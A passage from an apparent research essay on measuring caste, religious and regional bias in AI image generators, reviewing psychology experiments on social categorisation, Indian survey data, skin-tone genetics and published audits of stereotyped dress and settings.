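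The method benefits from knowledge that an outside auditor may lack. At family gatherings, one of the paper's first two authors sat with everyone else, while the other often had to sit in a place set aside for particular castes. Someone with that experience will notice seating in a picture that a foreign auditor might ignore. Other researchers relied on similar knowledge in earlier workshops with South Asian participants. Such a reading can show that Gemini sometimes draws these scenes and explain why they matter, but it can't show how often Gemini draws them.

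### Comparing models without categories

Developers and regulators usually want to know whether one model is better than another, or better than last year's version. To compare them, they need the same prompts, the same groups and a number for each group. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate could compare Grok, Gemini and Claude because it gave all three the same kinds of prompt and sorted the names in their answers by caste. If every team interprets its pictures differently, nobody can tell whether Gemini has improved since December 2025.

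Counting by category can also reveal inequality that an overall average hides. Goli (2026), in *What Telangana's Census-Scale Survey Reveals About Caste in Modern India*, compared deprivation across 242 castes in one Indian state. Economic growth and the move to cities had improved the averages but left the gap between high and low castes unchanged, which could be discovered only by recording people's caste.

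Singh and colleagues accept that categories are useful for identifying kinds of harm. They also admit that they used categories themselves, because names are a form of category and they sorted theirs into four groups. For future work, they suggest prompts with no names, such as people eating a meal. An auditor could count how many of those pictures contain Hindu symbols to measure what the generator shows by default. But with no names or labels, the auditor couldn't tell whether it treats Dalits worse than Brahmins.

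### Counting who holds the broom

Researchers have already scored relations between people in generated pictures, though for gender. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) asked DALL-E 3 for pictures of two people of different rank in the same field, such as an accounting manager and an accounting assistant. Each person counted as +1 if their gender matched the stereotype (a male manager or a female assistant) and −1 if it didn't. The score is the average multiplied by 100, so it is 0 if matches and mismatches are equal in number and 100 if everyone matches.

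The score was 4.62 when DALL-E 3 drew the roles separately and 18.98 when it drew them together. Converting the results for each role to percentages shows that about 64% of people in powerful roles were women when they appeared alone, but about 60% were men when they appeared beside a subordinate. Someone who audited only single portraits would have concluded that DALL-E 3 favours women as managers.

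Auditors could adapt this test to caste by keeping the names fixed and counting which person is shown doing which task. A picture would score +1 if only the lower-caste person holds a broom, −1 if only the upper-caste person does, and 0 otherwise. Four upper-caste and four lower-caste names form 16 mixed pairs. Ten images of each pair in each name order would make 320 images, which would have cost about $12 at the price Singh and colleagues paid. If the lower-caste person alone held the broom in 96 images and the upper-caste person alone in 16, the average score would be (96 − 16) / 320, or 0.25.

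The auditor would have to specify in the prompt who stands on the left and who on the right, as Singh and colleagues do in some of their prompts, to know which person is which. Eight names are too few to represent thousands of jatis, and more images of the same names wouldn't solve that. A generator could score 0 by never drawing a broom, so auditors would need similar counts for who serves food, who sits on a chair and who leads.

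Human labellers would probably have to do much of the counting at first. Wan and Chang paid people to label gender because, when an image showed two people, the answers from a model that answers questions about pictures rarely matched the human labels. A program built to classify faces did well, but no such program exists for recognising who is serving or leading a prayer. Both tools are now old, and current models may do much better.

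Software is riskier to use for judging status than for identifying objects. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested four models on similar pictures of Black and white people. Three tended to give the white people higher status, and the difference was statistically significant for two. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), a test of gender bias in how models describe relationships, all the models gave men higher status when the picture was blank, the opposite of what four of them, including Gemini and GPT-4o, did with real pictures. An auditor should therefore use the software to identify who is holding the broom, but not to judge who ranks higher.

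Scores of this kind would answer part of Singh and colleagues' objection, because they record what two people do in relation to each other. But someone must still sort the names by caste and decide in advance which tasks to count. Few auditors would have thought to look for a "Bhangi Colony" banner before Singh and colleagues found one. Software that reads text could now search every new set of pictures for caste names on signs.

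## Which social categories people use in different societies

An auditor who uses skin tone scores in every country assumes that skin tone matters to people in every country. Critics who want local categories reply that an Indian viewer may care more about caste or religion. Both sides make claims about salience, which is how readily people in a society notice a category and use it to sort and judge others.

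Whether people notice a trait, whether they judge others by it, and whether it affects people's lives are separate questions. Most people notice whether a man has a beard, but in many places they treat him no differently for it. A mother's schooling affects her child's prospects a good deal, though classmates rarely know anything about it. So survey evidence that darker-skinned people have worse jobs doesn't establish that viewers sort pictures by skin tone, and an experiment on what viewers notice doesn't measure who gets the jobs.

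### Sorting by race and by team

People can't easily report what they notice about others, so psychologists infer it from the mistakes people make. A teacher who often calls one girl by another girl's name, but never by a boy's, is evidently sorting the pupils by sex. Taylor and colleagues built the memory-confusion experiment on this idea in 1978, and later researchers used the experiment to argue that people automatically sort everyone they meet by race, sex and age.

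Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001), in *Can race be erased?*, doubted that humans had evolved a special ability to notice race, because early humans travelled on foot and would almost never have met anyone of another race. They did need to know who was allied with whom. Kurzban and colleagues therefore proposed that people track alliances and notice any visible feature that predicts them. Race would be one such feature in a segregated society, and dress or dialect might be one elsewhere.

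They tested this on students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each student saw photographs of eight young men from two basketball teams that had been in a fight. Each team had two Black and two white players. The students read 24 hostile sentences from an argument between the teams, shown one at a time for 8.5 seconds next to a photograph of the speaker. After a minute on another task, the students took a surprise test in which they had to match every sentence to the man who said it.

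For any sentence there are seven wrong men to choose from. One shares the speaker's team and race, two share only his team, two share only his race, and two share neither. Someone guessing blindly would make twice as many errors of each of the last three kinds, so the researchers halved those counts. Suppose a student makes 3 errors within the same team and race, 4 within the team only, 6 within the race only and 2 with men who share neither. After halving, the counts are 3, 2, 3 and 1. The student's scores are:

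race = (3 + 3) − (2 + 1) = 3

team = (3 + 2) − (3 + 1) = 1

A score of 0 means that the student didn't sort by that category at all. This student sorted by both, and more by race.

When all the men wore the same colour, the students sorted them more strongly by race than by team. Kurzban and colleagues measured the strength of sorting as an effect size from 0 to 1, which was 0.67 for race and 0.31 for team. When one team wore grey and the other yellow, sorting by team rose to 0.79 and sorting by race fell to 0.49. With photographs of different men, the same change reduced sorting by race from 0.57 to 0.15, which was not distinguishable from zero. In a version with men and women instead of Black and white men, sorting by sex fell only from 0.91 to 0.84.

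Less than four minutes of reading had apparently weakened a lifelong habit. Later researchers found a smaller effect. In *Can race really be erased?*, Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014) announced their method and criteria for success in advance, then ran the experiment online with 463 Americans. They also collected the results of an earlier attempt by Johnson and Cesario. The table gives the average race score in each experiment. Cohen's d is the drop divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

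| Experiment | Participants | Race score, same shirts | Race score, team shirts | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzban and colleagues, first photographs | 107 | 2.30 | 1.40 | 0.37 |
| Kurzban and colleagues, new photographs | 103 | 1.86 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Johnson and Cesario | 175 | 1.84 | 1.44 | 0.16 |
| Voorspoels and colleagues | 463 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 0.19 |

The score fell every time, but in the largest experiment it fell by less than a third, and the drop was barely statistically significant. Participants in that experiment still clearly sorted the men by race.

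Pietraszewski (2021), in *The correct way to test the hypothesis*, points out that the original experiment also had a design flaw, which had gone unnoticed through more than a thousand citations. In both versions, the men belonged to two mixed-race teams that anyone could work out from the sentences, and only the shirts changed. The experiment therefore showed how coloured shirts affect sorting by race, although the theory was about the effect of teams. Halving the error counts also biased the effect sizes.

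Pietraszewski ran a new test with 396 students at the same university, using a better correction. In the baseline version, the people wore shirts of two colours but belonged to no teams. Students ignored the shirts and sorted strongly by race, at 0.75. When the same shirts marked rival teams, sorting by race fell to 0.49 for basketball and 0.53 for football. Sorting by sex was 0.80 in the baseline version, 0.71 for basketball and 0.82 for football.

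In another version, the shirts stayed visible during the memory test, and students no longer sorted the men by race. The drop to about 0.5 is the better estimate of the effect, because with the shirts visible, a student who remembered only that an insult came from the yellow team could pick one of the men in yellow. Pietraszewski included this version partly to find out how much that shortcut matters.

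The effect also occurs without conflict. Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, replaced the teams with two charity groups whose members all wore grey. Participants again sorted less by race, although nothing in the pictures showed who belonged to which group.

The theory has reasonable support, and it suggests that one visible measure may not work for the whole world. If people notice race because it predicts who sides with whom, they should notice other characteristics in places where those predict alliances. But the participants in these experiments were Americans looking at Black and white faces. They didn't have to tell a 4 from a 6 on the Monk skin tone scale, and a category with two well-known names may be much easier to remember than a shade.

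### Accent, ethnicity and race among children

Children are useful for studying how people judge one another because they are still learning which differences matter to the adults around them. In *Accent Trumps Race in Guiding Children's Social Preferences*, Kinzler, Shutts and colleagues (2009) showed pairs of children's faces to five-year-olds from mostly white neighbourhoods around Boston and asked which child they wanted as a friend. Each of the main tests included 16 five-year-olds.

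White children chose a white child over a Black child as a friend 77% of the time when they saw only silent faces. When the white child spoke English with a French accent and the Black child had an American accent, they chose the Black child 71% of the time. The French accent wasn't hard to follow, since children who were asked whom they understood picked the accented English speaker over a French speaker 85% of the time. But they had no reliable preference between those two speakers as friends.

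Children in Boston might have met more kinds of faces than accents. To test this, Kinzler and colleagues stretched some faces until they looked unnatural. Children avoided the stretched faces when the faces were silent, but picked them 81% of the time when they had the American accent and the normal faces had the French one.

Black and white American children may weigh language and race differently. In a later experiment, children saw a picture of a child who spoke English or French and chose which of two adults that child would grow up to be. White children aged five and six often chose the adult who spoke the same language, even if that adult was of another race. African American children of that age chose the adult of the same race, according to the University of Chicago's *Language may be dominant social marker for young children*. People within a single country can evidently differ in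 which category they use, perhaps because race has more consequences for some of them.

In Israel, the strongest social category is whether someone is a Jew or an Arab. In *The role of language, appearance, and culture in children's social category-based induction*, Diesendruck and haLevi (2006) measured how readily children and adults assume that what is true of one member of a group is true of another. Both age groups drew more conclusions from "Jew" and "Arab" than from any other social label tested. Kindergarten children relied on the label rather than the person's appearance.

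Birnbaum, Deeb and colleagues (2010), in *The development of social essentialism*, tested 144 secular Jewish, religious Jewish and Muslim Arab children, from kindergarten to the sixth grade. When the researchers named the groups, the children, especially the religious Jewish children, drew conclusions about people most strongly from ethnicity. When the children saw only pictures, the differences between the three communities disappeared. Children from all three communities were equally good at recognising the groups by sight, so the differences came from how much meaning they had learned to attach to the group names.

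People can notice a group more while believing less that its members are alike. *Seeing isn't believing* (Deeb, Segall and colleagues, 2011) studied 516 Israeli children, some of whom attended schools that mix Jews and Arabs. Ethnicity was more salient to the children at mixed schools, particularly the Jewish ones. Yet these children were less inclined to think of Jews and Arabs as different by nature, according to the summary in *Essentialization of Social Categories Across Development in Two Cultures* (Davoodi, Soley and colleagues, 2019). Measuring only how much the children noticed ethnicity would have made the mixed schools look worse.

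Very few researchers have put the same questions to children in two countries. Diesendruck, Goldfein-Elbaz and colleagues (2013) did so in *Cross-cultural differences in children's beliefs about the objectivity of social categories*, with 109 children aged five and ten in the United States and Israel. They showed the children three pictures, such as two women and a man, and asked whether people in another country could be right to group them differently. Children in both countries thought that gender was a matter of fact and that occupation was flexible, but they differed on race and ethnicity. Older American children were more likely than younger ones to see Black and white people as different by nature, while older Israeli children were less likely to. Israeli children already saw Jews and Arabs as different by nature in kindergarten.

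Davoodi and colleagues then compared Turkey and the United States on five categories: gender, nationality, religion, wealth and support for a sports team. The 74 children in Turkey and 73 in the United States put the categories in a similar order, as did 223 adults. The researchers had expected large differences, since Turkey has a history of conflict over nationality and far less religious variety in its schools. The similarity means that some categories may apply more widely across societies than the Israeli results suggest. Skin colour wasn't among the five, so the study can't show whether it is one of these more widely used categories.

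South Africa makes it possible to separate skin colour from being in the majority, because white people there are a small minority with high status. At a racially mixed primary school, Black, white and multiracial children tended to prefer white people. Black children in a township preferred their own gender but not their own race. Status can therefore matter more to children than a group's size or familiarity. These findings are good evidence that race is salient in South Africa, but they don't show how children there would rank it against language or religion.

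### Caste, religion and skin colour among children in Gujarat

The most relevant evidence on India comes from *Religion insulates ingroup evaluations* (Dunham, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2013). They tested 301 children, with an average age of about 12, at two English-language schools in Vadodara, Gujarat. One school was almost entirely Hindu and the other was about half Hindu and half Muslim.

The children rated the importance of seven categories. School and surname came first, followed by religion. Language, gender and caste came next, with similar ratings, and skin colour was last by a clear margin. Caste may have mattered more to the children than its rating shows, because a child who called surnames important could have been thinking of caste or religion.

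This ranking is evidence against skin tone as a universal measure if the children answered candidly, but they may not have. A twelve-year-old who has heard that it is rude to comment on complexion has a reason to call it unimportant. Vadodara has also had severe violence between Hindus and Muslims, including during the 2002 riots across Gujarat, which could make religion more prominent there than in a more peaceful city. Fewer than 2% of the pupils were Dalits, and families who use English-language schools aren't typical of the state.

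Dunham and colleagues also used a test that leaves less room for politeness. In the Implicit Association Test, children press one of two keys as fast as they can to sort words and cartoon faces. In one round "Brahmin" shares a key with smiling faces and "Dalit" with frowning ones, and in another round the pairing is reversed. A child who thinks better of Brahmins should be faster in the first arrangement. The score is:

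D = (average time with "Dalit" and smiles together − average time with "Brahmin" and smiles together) / standard deviation of the times

The average score for caste was 0.23. A child would get that score by taking 900 milliseconds in one arrangement and 820 in the other, with a standard deviation of 350 (80/350). Hindu children of different castes had similar scores, and so did Muslim children. The evidence is weakest for Dalits, since only five took this test.

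Unlike with caste, Hindu and Muslim children each favoured their own religious group, by 0.28 and 0.26 respectively. Children at the bottom of the caste order seem to have absorbed its ranking, but Muslim children do not seem to have absorbed a similar ranking by religion. Psychologists disagree about how well such scores predict behaviour, but the children's explicit answers showed the same caste ranking. Of those asked how most people see Brahmins, 76% chose "nice", compared with 20% for Dalits. They also expected Brahmins to be less willing to eat with, play with or marry Dalits than Dalits would be to do so with Brahmins.

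None of this required anyone to look different. The caste test used words in unusual fonts and no photographs. In another task, the researchers blended eight Indian men's faces and added random patterns of light and dark to produce hundreds of slightly different faces. Each child labelled 340 of them as Brahmin or Dalit, and the researchers averaged the faces under each label to find out what the child imagined. Adults who knew nothing about the labels rated the "Brahmin" faces as warmer and more competent, and American and Indian adults agreed closely.

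These faces could have shown whether the children pictured Dalits as darker, but Dunham and colleagues reported only warmth and competence. The study compares children's stated opinions about skin colour and caste, but its association tests of unspoken attitudes covered only caste and religion.

### Friendship and marriage in India

Adults' choices of friends and spouses are harder to dismiss as politeness. *Religion in India* (Sahgal, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Interviewers spoke to 29,999 people face to face in 26 states, according to The Quint, and worked in 17 languages between late 2019 and early 2020, according to Quartz.

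| Answer | Caste | Religion |
|---|---|---|
| All close friends belong to own group | 24% | 45% |
| Most close friends belong to own group | 46% | 40% |
| Very important to stop women marrying outside the group | 64% | 67% |
| Very important to stop men marrying outside the group | 62% | 65% |

More Indians have mostly friends of their own religion (85%) than mostly friends of their own caste (70%), but this doesn't show that religion is the stronger barrier to friendship. About four fifths of Indians are Hindu, so a Hindu who picked friends at random would still have mostly Hindu friends. No caste category is nearly as large. The Other Backward Classes and related groups make up 35% of the people surveyed, and a single jati is much smaller. The 70% figure is therefore further from random mixing than it appears. Some of the separation arises because castes often live in different parts of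 a village, so people can end up with friends of their own caste without rejecting anyone.

The answers on marriage are more direct because they concern a rule people want to enforce. They also vary widely within India. Pew Research Center found that 82% of people in central India thought it very important to stop men marrying outside their caste, compared with 35% in the south. An auditor who treats caste as "the Indian category" would miss this regional difference, which is as large as many differences between countries.

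Caste seems less pressing when people are asked about discrimination. Only 20% of Indians said Scheduled Castes faced a lot of it. Among members of the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, 17% said they had personally faced caste discrimination in the previous year. For Scheduled Castes alone, the figure was 38% in the northeast and 14% in the east. Someone who rarely mixes with other castes has fewer chances to be turned away, and may see separate seating as normal rather than discriminatory. Among Brahmins, 29% said they would not accept a Dalit neighbour.

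These figures can't be compared with an equivalent figure for skin colour. The newspaper advertisements that Utley and Darity studied show that many families want a fair bride or groom, but Indian newspapers often group such advertisements by caste or community. A family can therefore look for someone fair within its own caste. In that case, caste determines who is eligible and skin colour affects whom the family prefers, so there is no single answer to which matters more.

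### Schooling and work in Latin America

The strongest evidence that skin tone matters socially concerns life chances, and much of it comes from Latin America. In the eight countries that Telles et al. studied, people whom interviewers rated as darker generally had less schooling. Measuring skin colour often revealed inequality that did not show up in the official census categories.

In Brazil, more than two fifths of people describe themselves to the census as *pardo*, or brown, a category that covers people who look very different from one another. In *The Consequences of "Race and Color" in Brazil* (2016), Ellis Monk used a national survey in which interviewers had rated each person's skin colour. These ratings predicted education and occupational status better than the census categories did. Two people who both tick *pardo* can apparently have quite different prospects, and a skin tone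 scale picks up some of that difference.

In *Stratification by Skin Color in Contemporary Mexico* (2010), Andrés Villarreal found that Mexicans with darker skin had less schooling and lower-status jobs, and were more likely to be poor, even after he allowed for other differences between them. Mexico didn't have a familiar set of racial labels like the American one, so it is a good example of inequality by skin colour without firm categories.

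The ratings may be biased because interviewers make them in respondents' homes, where they can see the furniture and clothes. If a comfortable home makes a person look lighter to the interviewer, some of the link between colour and status comes from the effect of status on the rating. This is plausible, since a person's race affected how dark Cook and colleagues' raters judged the skin to be. It is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Kricheli Katz and colleagues found an effect of tanning on employment without relying on anyone's rating.

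Caste also predicts life chances in India, though Pew's measure of hardship shows only a modest link. Among people who had been unable to afford food, housing or medical care in the previous year, 37% belonged to Scheduled Castes or Tribes, compared with 31% of people who had not had this difficulty. The odds of hardship were therefore about 1.3 times as high for members of these groups as for other Indians. The question covered only one year and three basic needs, so it would miss differences in land, savings or type of work. Highly educated people were more likely to belong to the higher castes.

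Without an Indian survey that records skin tone, researchers can't compare the effects of skin tone and caste on people's prospects there. The Trinidadian data offer limited evidence. They link skin tone to education among people of Indian descent, but in a country where caste has lost most of its influence, so they don't show how much skin tone matters where caste is still strong.

### How closely skin tone follows caste

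If darker skin and lower caste nearly always went together in India, an auditor could learn about caste by measuring skin tone. Families have married within their jati for many generations, so differences in average skin tone between jatis could easily persist, and geneticists have measured how large these differences are.

Anshuman Mishra and colleagues, in *Genotype-Phenotype Study of the Middle Gangetic Plain in India* (2017), measured the skin of 1,167 people in a region of northern India. Social groupings, based largely on caste, accounted for about 32% of the variation in skin colour. The remaining two thirds or so was variation within the groups.

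A simplified case shows how much overlap this allows. Suppose there were only two groups of equal size, each with a bell-shaped spread of skin tones. If d is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations within a group, then:

share of variation explained by group = d² / (d² + 4)

For a share of 0.32, d is about 1.4. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the person from the group with darker skin on average would be the lighter of the two roughly one time in six. With several castes, many of them close in average tone, this would happen more often for some pairs of castes and less often for others.

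The overlap should be larger across India as a whole, because skin tone also varies by region. A Brahmin from Tamil Nadu may well be darker than a Dalit from Punjab. *The Influences of Genes, the Environment, and Social Factors on the Evolution of Skin Color Diversity in India*, by Iliescu and colleagues (2018), compared ten populations from north to south. They concluded that social factors and the history of each population had shaped skin colour more than sunlight had. That history includes caste, migration and the separation of tribal groups, and a skin tone score doesn't distinguish their effects.

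Pigmentation researchers usually measure the inside of the upper arm, which gets little sun, while image audits measure faces. Dalits and Adivasis do much of India's outdoor labour, which tans the face. Sun exposure at work may therefore make the link between caste and visible skin tone stronger than the arm measurements suggest, at least where caste still determines who works outside.

People may also believe that caste and skin tone are more closely linked than they are, as some voters in the Delhi experiment perhaps did. A generator trained on pictures and captions made by such people could learn the same stereotype, which may be why the Dalit cleaner Sora generated had darker skin than its Brahmin priest. But because skin tone overlaps so much between castes, an auditor can't use it to estimate how many Dalits a generator draws when the prompt names no caste.

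### Comparing all the categories at once

In some societies, skin tone is not what people notice or judge by first. Israeli children draw conclusions about people from the categories "Jew" and "Arab", and children in Vadodara put religion and caste above skin colour. In Brazil, by contrast, skin tone predicts a person's schooling better than the local official categories do. Almost nobody has tested skin tone and caste together in India, so an auditor could not rank the two there from these findings.

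*The Relative Importance of Language in Guiding Social Preferences Through Development*, a review of research on children, notes that most researchers compare two groups within one category, such as two races or two genders. Relatively few compare the categories with one another using the same method and the same children. According to *Children's Use of Race in Their Social Judgments* (2025), researchers who study race have also tended to test white children in majority-white countries.

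The largest current project, the Developing Belief Network, won't fill the gap. Its researchers study religious belief among children in many countries and ask them about religion, gender and wealth, but not caste. *The development and diversity of religious cognition and behavior* (2024) explains that the children see groups of people as silhouettes, which have no skin tone, and hear a researcher name each group. The network kept the same three categories for its second round, described in *Working across religions, cultures, settings, and development* (2025).

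Researchers in India could do better with a version of the basketball experiment that shows eight men arguing at a public meeting. Each man would have a different combination of lighter or darker skin, a Brahmin or a Dalit surname, and a pressed shirt or a worn vest. For any sentence, three of the seven men who didn't say it would share the speaker's skin tone and four would not, and the same holds for surname and dress. The researchers could correct for this uneven split, then compare how strongly participants sorted the men by each feature.

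Researchers would have to choose the faces carefully, because a very wide gap in skin tone would make it outweigh the other cues, and a narrow gap would do the reverse. Participants would also have to recognise the surnames, so a single set would not work for all of India. People in central India are more than twice as likely as those in the south to insist on marriage within caste, so a result from Bhopal might not hold in Chennai.

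## Whether caste, religion and region can be read from a picture

An auditor can count caste or religion in generated images only if something in the picture shows it. Almost every picture of a face shows skin tone, but caste depends on descent, religion on upbringing and belief, and regional identity on where a family comes from. A generated person has no family, beliefs or home, so the auditor has only the face, clothes and background to go on.

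### What a face reveals

Faces offer slight clues to region. Katti and Arun (2017), in *Are you from North or South India?*, showed 129 people cropped photographs of Indian faces and asked whether each person came from the north or the south. They adjusted all the photographs to the same overall pattern of light and dark, which removed most differences in skin tone. The viewers were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best computer programs did about as well. The task was easier than placing faces from all over India, because the northern and southern groups excluded states with distinctive identities, such as Kerala and West Bengal.

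An accuracy of 64% is too low for counting people. Suppose viewers mistake northerners for southerners as often as the reverse, and let s be the true share of southerners. Then:

reported share = 0.64s + 0.36(1 − s) = 0.36 + 0.28s

Viewers would report 36% southerners for a generator that drew none, and 64% for one that drew only southerners. An auditor who knew the error rates could calculate s from the reported share, but any error in that share would be multiplied by 1/0.28, or about 3.6. The error rates might also be different for generated faces, and nobody could check, because a generated face has no true region to compare with the guess. Software has a further problem, because a program that Katti and Arun trained on one of their two sets of photographs was right only 55% to 57% of the time on the other.

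Some evidence suggests that faces also give clues to religion. Rule, Garrett and Ambady (2010), in *On the Perception of Religious Group Membership from Faces*, gave 23 American students 160 greyscale photographs of white Americans, half of them Mormons, cropped to exclude clothing and necklaces. The students told Mormons from non-Mormons somewhat better than chance. Later experiments suggested that the cue was Mormons' healthier-looking skin, which may come from avoiding alcohol and tobacco. An auditor cannot use such a small difference, found in one American group, to count Muslims or Hindus.

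Researchers who wanted pictures to show caste have had to choose the visual signs themselves. For an experiment in Chennai, reported in *The Role of Indian Caste Identity and Caste Inconsistent Norms*, Sankaran, Sekerdej and von Hecker (2017) chose lighter, better-groomed faces with little facial hair for high-caste men and the opposite for low-caste men, and added typical names. Between 75% and 81% of the 102 participants assigned each man to the intended caste. But the question listed the men's names, so the result doesn't show how much the faces helped. An auditor who used the same signs would count a dark, unshaven Brahmin as low-caste, and would identify people as Dalit only where a generator had drawn the stereotype.

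### Counting Muslims by their clothes

Religion has more visible signs than caste, such as the skullcap, the headscarf and the cross. But only some members of a religion wear them. Counting a religion's members by these signs is therefore circular, because everyone counted will be wearing one.

Suppose two generators each draw 100 Indian office workers from prompts that state the person's religion. Fourteen of the prompts specify a Muslim, which is about the Muslim share of India's population. Generator A draws all 14 in skullcaps or headscarves. Generator B draws 4 of them that way and the other 10 in the same kinds of shirts and kurtas as their colleagues. An auditor who sees only the pictures and counts headwear would report 14% Muslims for A and 4% for B. Although both generators drew the same number of Muslims, A would appear more representative because it stereotyped them.

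Ignoring people of other religions who cover their heads, the count is a product of two quantities:

counted share = share of Muslims × share of Muslims drawn in religious dress

If 14% of the people pictured wear Muslim religious dress, it could be that 14% are Muslim and all of them wear it, or that 35% are Muslim and 40% of those do. The pictures alone can't show which is true. With a neutral prompt such as "an office worker", the problem is more basic, because there is no fact about whether a generated man in a plain shirt is Muslim.

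Auditors avoid this circular reasoning as long as they report skin tone as skin tone, because the colour they measure is the characteristic they want to count. Their reasoning becomes circular again if they use dark skin to count Dalits.

Counting headwear also affects majorities and minorities differently. *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o* (Ferreira, 2024) uses the sociological term "marked" for characteristics that people notice as exceptions, while they treat a dominant group as the default. In India, many viewers would probably take the man in the plain shirt for a Hindu. The count would then include Muslims only when they looked different from everyone else.

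A headscarf in a generated picture can therefore be welcome or unwelcome. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes an Arabic AI system made for Qatar and other Arab and Islamic settings. It reports that general-purpose generators under-represent the region's clothing, and that many users there expect pictures to respect local norms of modesty. The system's developers built their own image generator partly to correct this, so for them more headscarves can be an improvement. Muslims elsewhere have complained of seeing too many. Both complaints can be right, because a user in Doha may ask for a family and get only Western clothes, while a user in Lahore may ask for a street scene and get only prayer caps.

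### Dress and setting in generated images

The complaint about prayer caps comes from *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 36 people with close knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh, who each attended two 90-minute focus groups. Participants suggested what to ask the generators for, and the researchers turned the suggestions into 120 prompts and ran each on two of four generators. In the second session, each participant judged pictures from four or five prompts.

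One participant noted that every man shown for "Political protest in Pakistan" wore a shalwar kameez, a long shirt over loose trousers, and that most had prayer caps. Nobody wore Western clothes, which are common among Pakistani men. Participants objected to seeing headscarves in every picture of Muslim women, though they didn't object to them in pictures of Eid, a religious festival. A simple count of headscarves wouldn't reveal this lack of variety.

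Qadri and colleagues showed each participant only a few pictures, so they can't say how common the pattern was. Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues generated more images for *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025). They define exoticism as exaggerating some features of a culture, often at the expense of accuracy. They asked Stable Diffusion for 25 images per prompt of people doing everyday things such as cooking, hiking and playing golf. The prompts covered 13 countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania, as well as the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

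They then compared each set with pictures of "a person" from the same country, using the CLIP similarity measure from Ghosh's caste test. If the people pictured are dressed for the activity, similarity should be low. It averaged 0.40 for the three Western countries and 0.74 for the other 13, where it ranged from 0.63 for Colombia to 0.88 for Papua New Guinea. Whatever the activity, the generator gave Mexicans sombreros and Egyptians pharaohs' striped headcloths. Similar backgrounds can also raise the score, but probably by less than clothes do. In one pair the researchers show, only the background differs, and the similarity is still 0.91.

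Ghosh and colleagues also looked at groups within India. The generators drew a Muslim surgeon and a Muslim cricketer in skullcaps, while a Hindu surgeon wore a surgical cap. A Brahmin professor sat in a classroom, and a Dalit professor taught outdoors with students on the ground. A speaker from Delhi addressed an auditorium of people dressed in many colours, while the speaker and audience in Nagaland, in the northeast, wore red. These are selected examples without counts, so they show that the generators can produce such pictures but not how often.

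In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) counted how often two image generators showed people in traditional dress. DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro each drew people from 206 countries, with one picture per country for each of five activities. The activities were cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing football and working on a laptop. Traditional dress appeared in 28.4% of the 2,060 pictures overall, in 70.4% of those for the Middle East and North Africa, and in 65.0% of those for South Asia.

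Traditional dress isn't necessarily a mistake, since many people in those regions wear it every day. It is harder to defend in the jogging and football pictures, 15.9% of which showed someone in clothes unsuited to the exercise. Gemini, the newer generator, did no better than DALL-E 3. Part of the cause lies outside the image generator, because OpenAI's software rewrites a user's prompt before DALL-E 3 draws it. For the cooking prompts, the software added the word "traditional" 88% of the time.

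Recognising a region within a country depends even more on the background. One of Qadri and colleagues' participants found nothing recognisable as Varanasi in pictures of children eating street food there. In *Imagining the Far East* (2025), a study of how viewers judged generated pictures of East Asian women, a participant asked for a beautiful woman from northern China and got southern scenery. A program that measured only her face could not detect this mistake.

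### Naming the group in the prompt

Auditors can avoid this circularity by naming the category in the prompt, as Ghosh did with caste. They then know whom the image is supposed to show, so they don't need a skullcap to identify someone as Muslim. They can instead count skullcaps to measure stereotyping, since more of them in response to "a Muslim surgeon" indicate a stronger stereotype. With a neutral prompt, an auditor would have counted those skullcaps as inclusion.

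Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *ViSAGe*, applied this method to 135 nationalities. They began with 1,994 words from an existing collection of national stereotypes. Three annotators judged whether a picture could show each one, and only the 385 on which all three agreed stayed in. "Sombrero" is easy to see, for example, but "kind" is not. Stable Diffusion 1.4 then drew 15 pictures of each nationality. Other annotators, who weren't told the nationality, marked which words fitted each picture, choosing from stereotypes of that nationality and an equal number of random words. The score for a nationality is:

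stereotypical tendency = average likelihood of a stereotype / average likelihood of a random attribute

On average, stereotypes were three times as likely to appear as random attributes. Annotators saw poverty in about half of the "Bangladeshi" pictures. The ratio is less useful for ranking countries, because it becomes very large when random attributes are rare. It was 27 for Nigerians and infinite for Swedes, whose pictures matched none of the random attributes.

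Jha and colleagues also tested whether users could avoid the stereotype by asking for something else. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the default pictures were more similar to those from stereotyped prompts than to those from prompts with other attributes. Pictures of "a rich Bangladeshi person" looked much like pictures of "a poor Bangladeshi person", while rich and poor Swiss people looked quite different. The study used an early generator, and its method can find only stereotypes already on the list, which had 63 visual attributes for Australians and just one each for about 30 other groups.

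The more recent audit *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) included religion among seven categories. Each prompt describes two people, one of whom has a certain trait, without specifying which. In one prompt, a Christian and a Buddhist are neighbours, and one of them is unfriendly. Annotators recorded whether the picture gave the trait to the stereotyped person. Across all seven categories, pictures from four commercial generators did this in 25.9% of photographs, about 35% of storyboards and 44% of four-panel comics. Comics can identify people in captions and speech bubbles, so they depend less on dress.

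The pictures identified the Christian by a cross, the Jew by a kippah, and the Mormon by a white shirt and tie. Without such signs, annotators can't tell which neighbour belongs to which religion. Two older open generators gave neutral results 93.6% of the time, mostly because they failed to draw the details in the prompt. A generator can therefore avoid a bad score by leaving out the signs that make bias visible.

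The safest course is to count items of clothing without guessing the wearer's identity from them. Wan and colleagues describe a study of gender in which Zhang and colleagues trained software to recognise items such as trousers, then compared how often each item appeared when the prompt named a gender and when it didn't. An auditor could request 100 pictures each of "an Indian surgeon", "an Indian Hindu surgeon" and "an Indian Muslim surgeon" and count the skullcaps. If there were 60 in the Muslim set and none in the others (again, invented numbers), adding the word "Muslim" would have changed the clothing in 60% of pictures.

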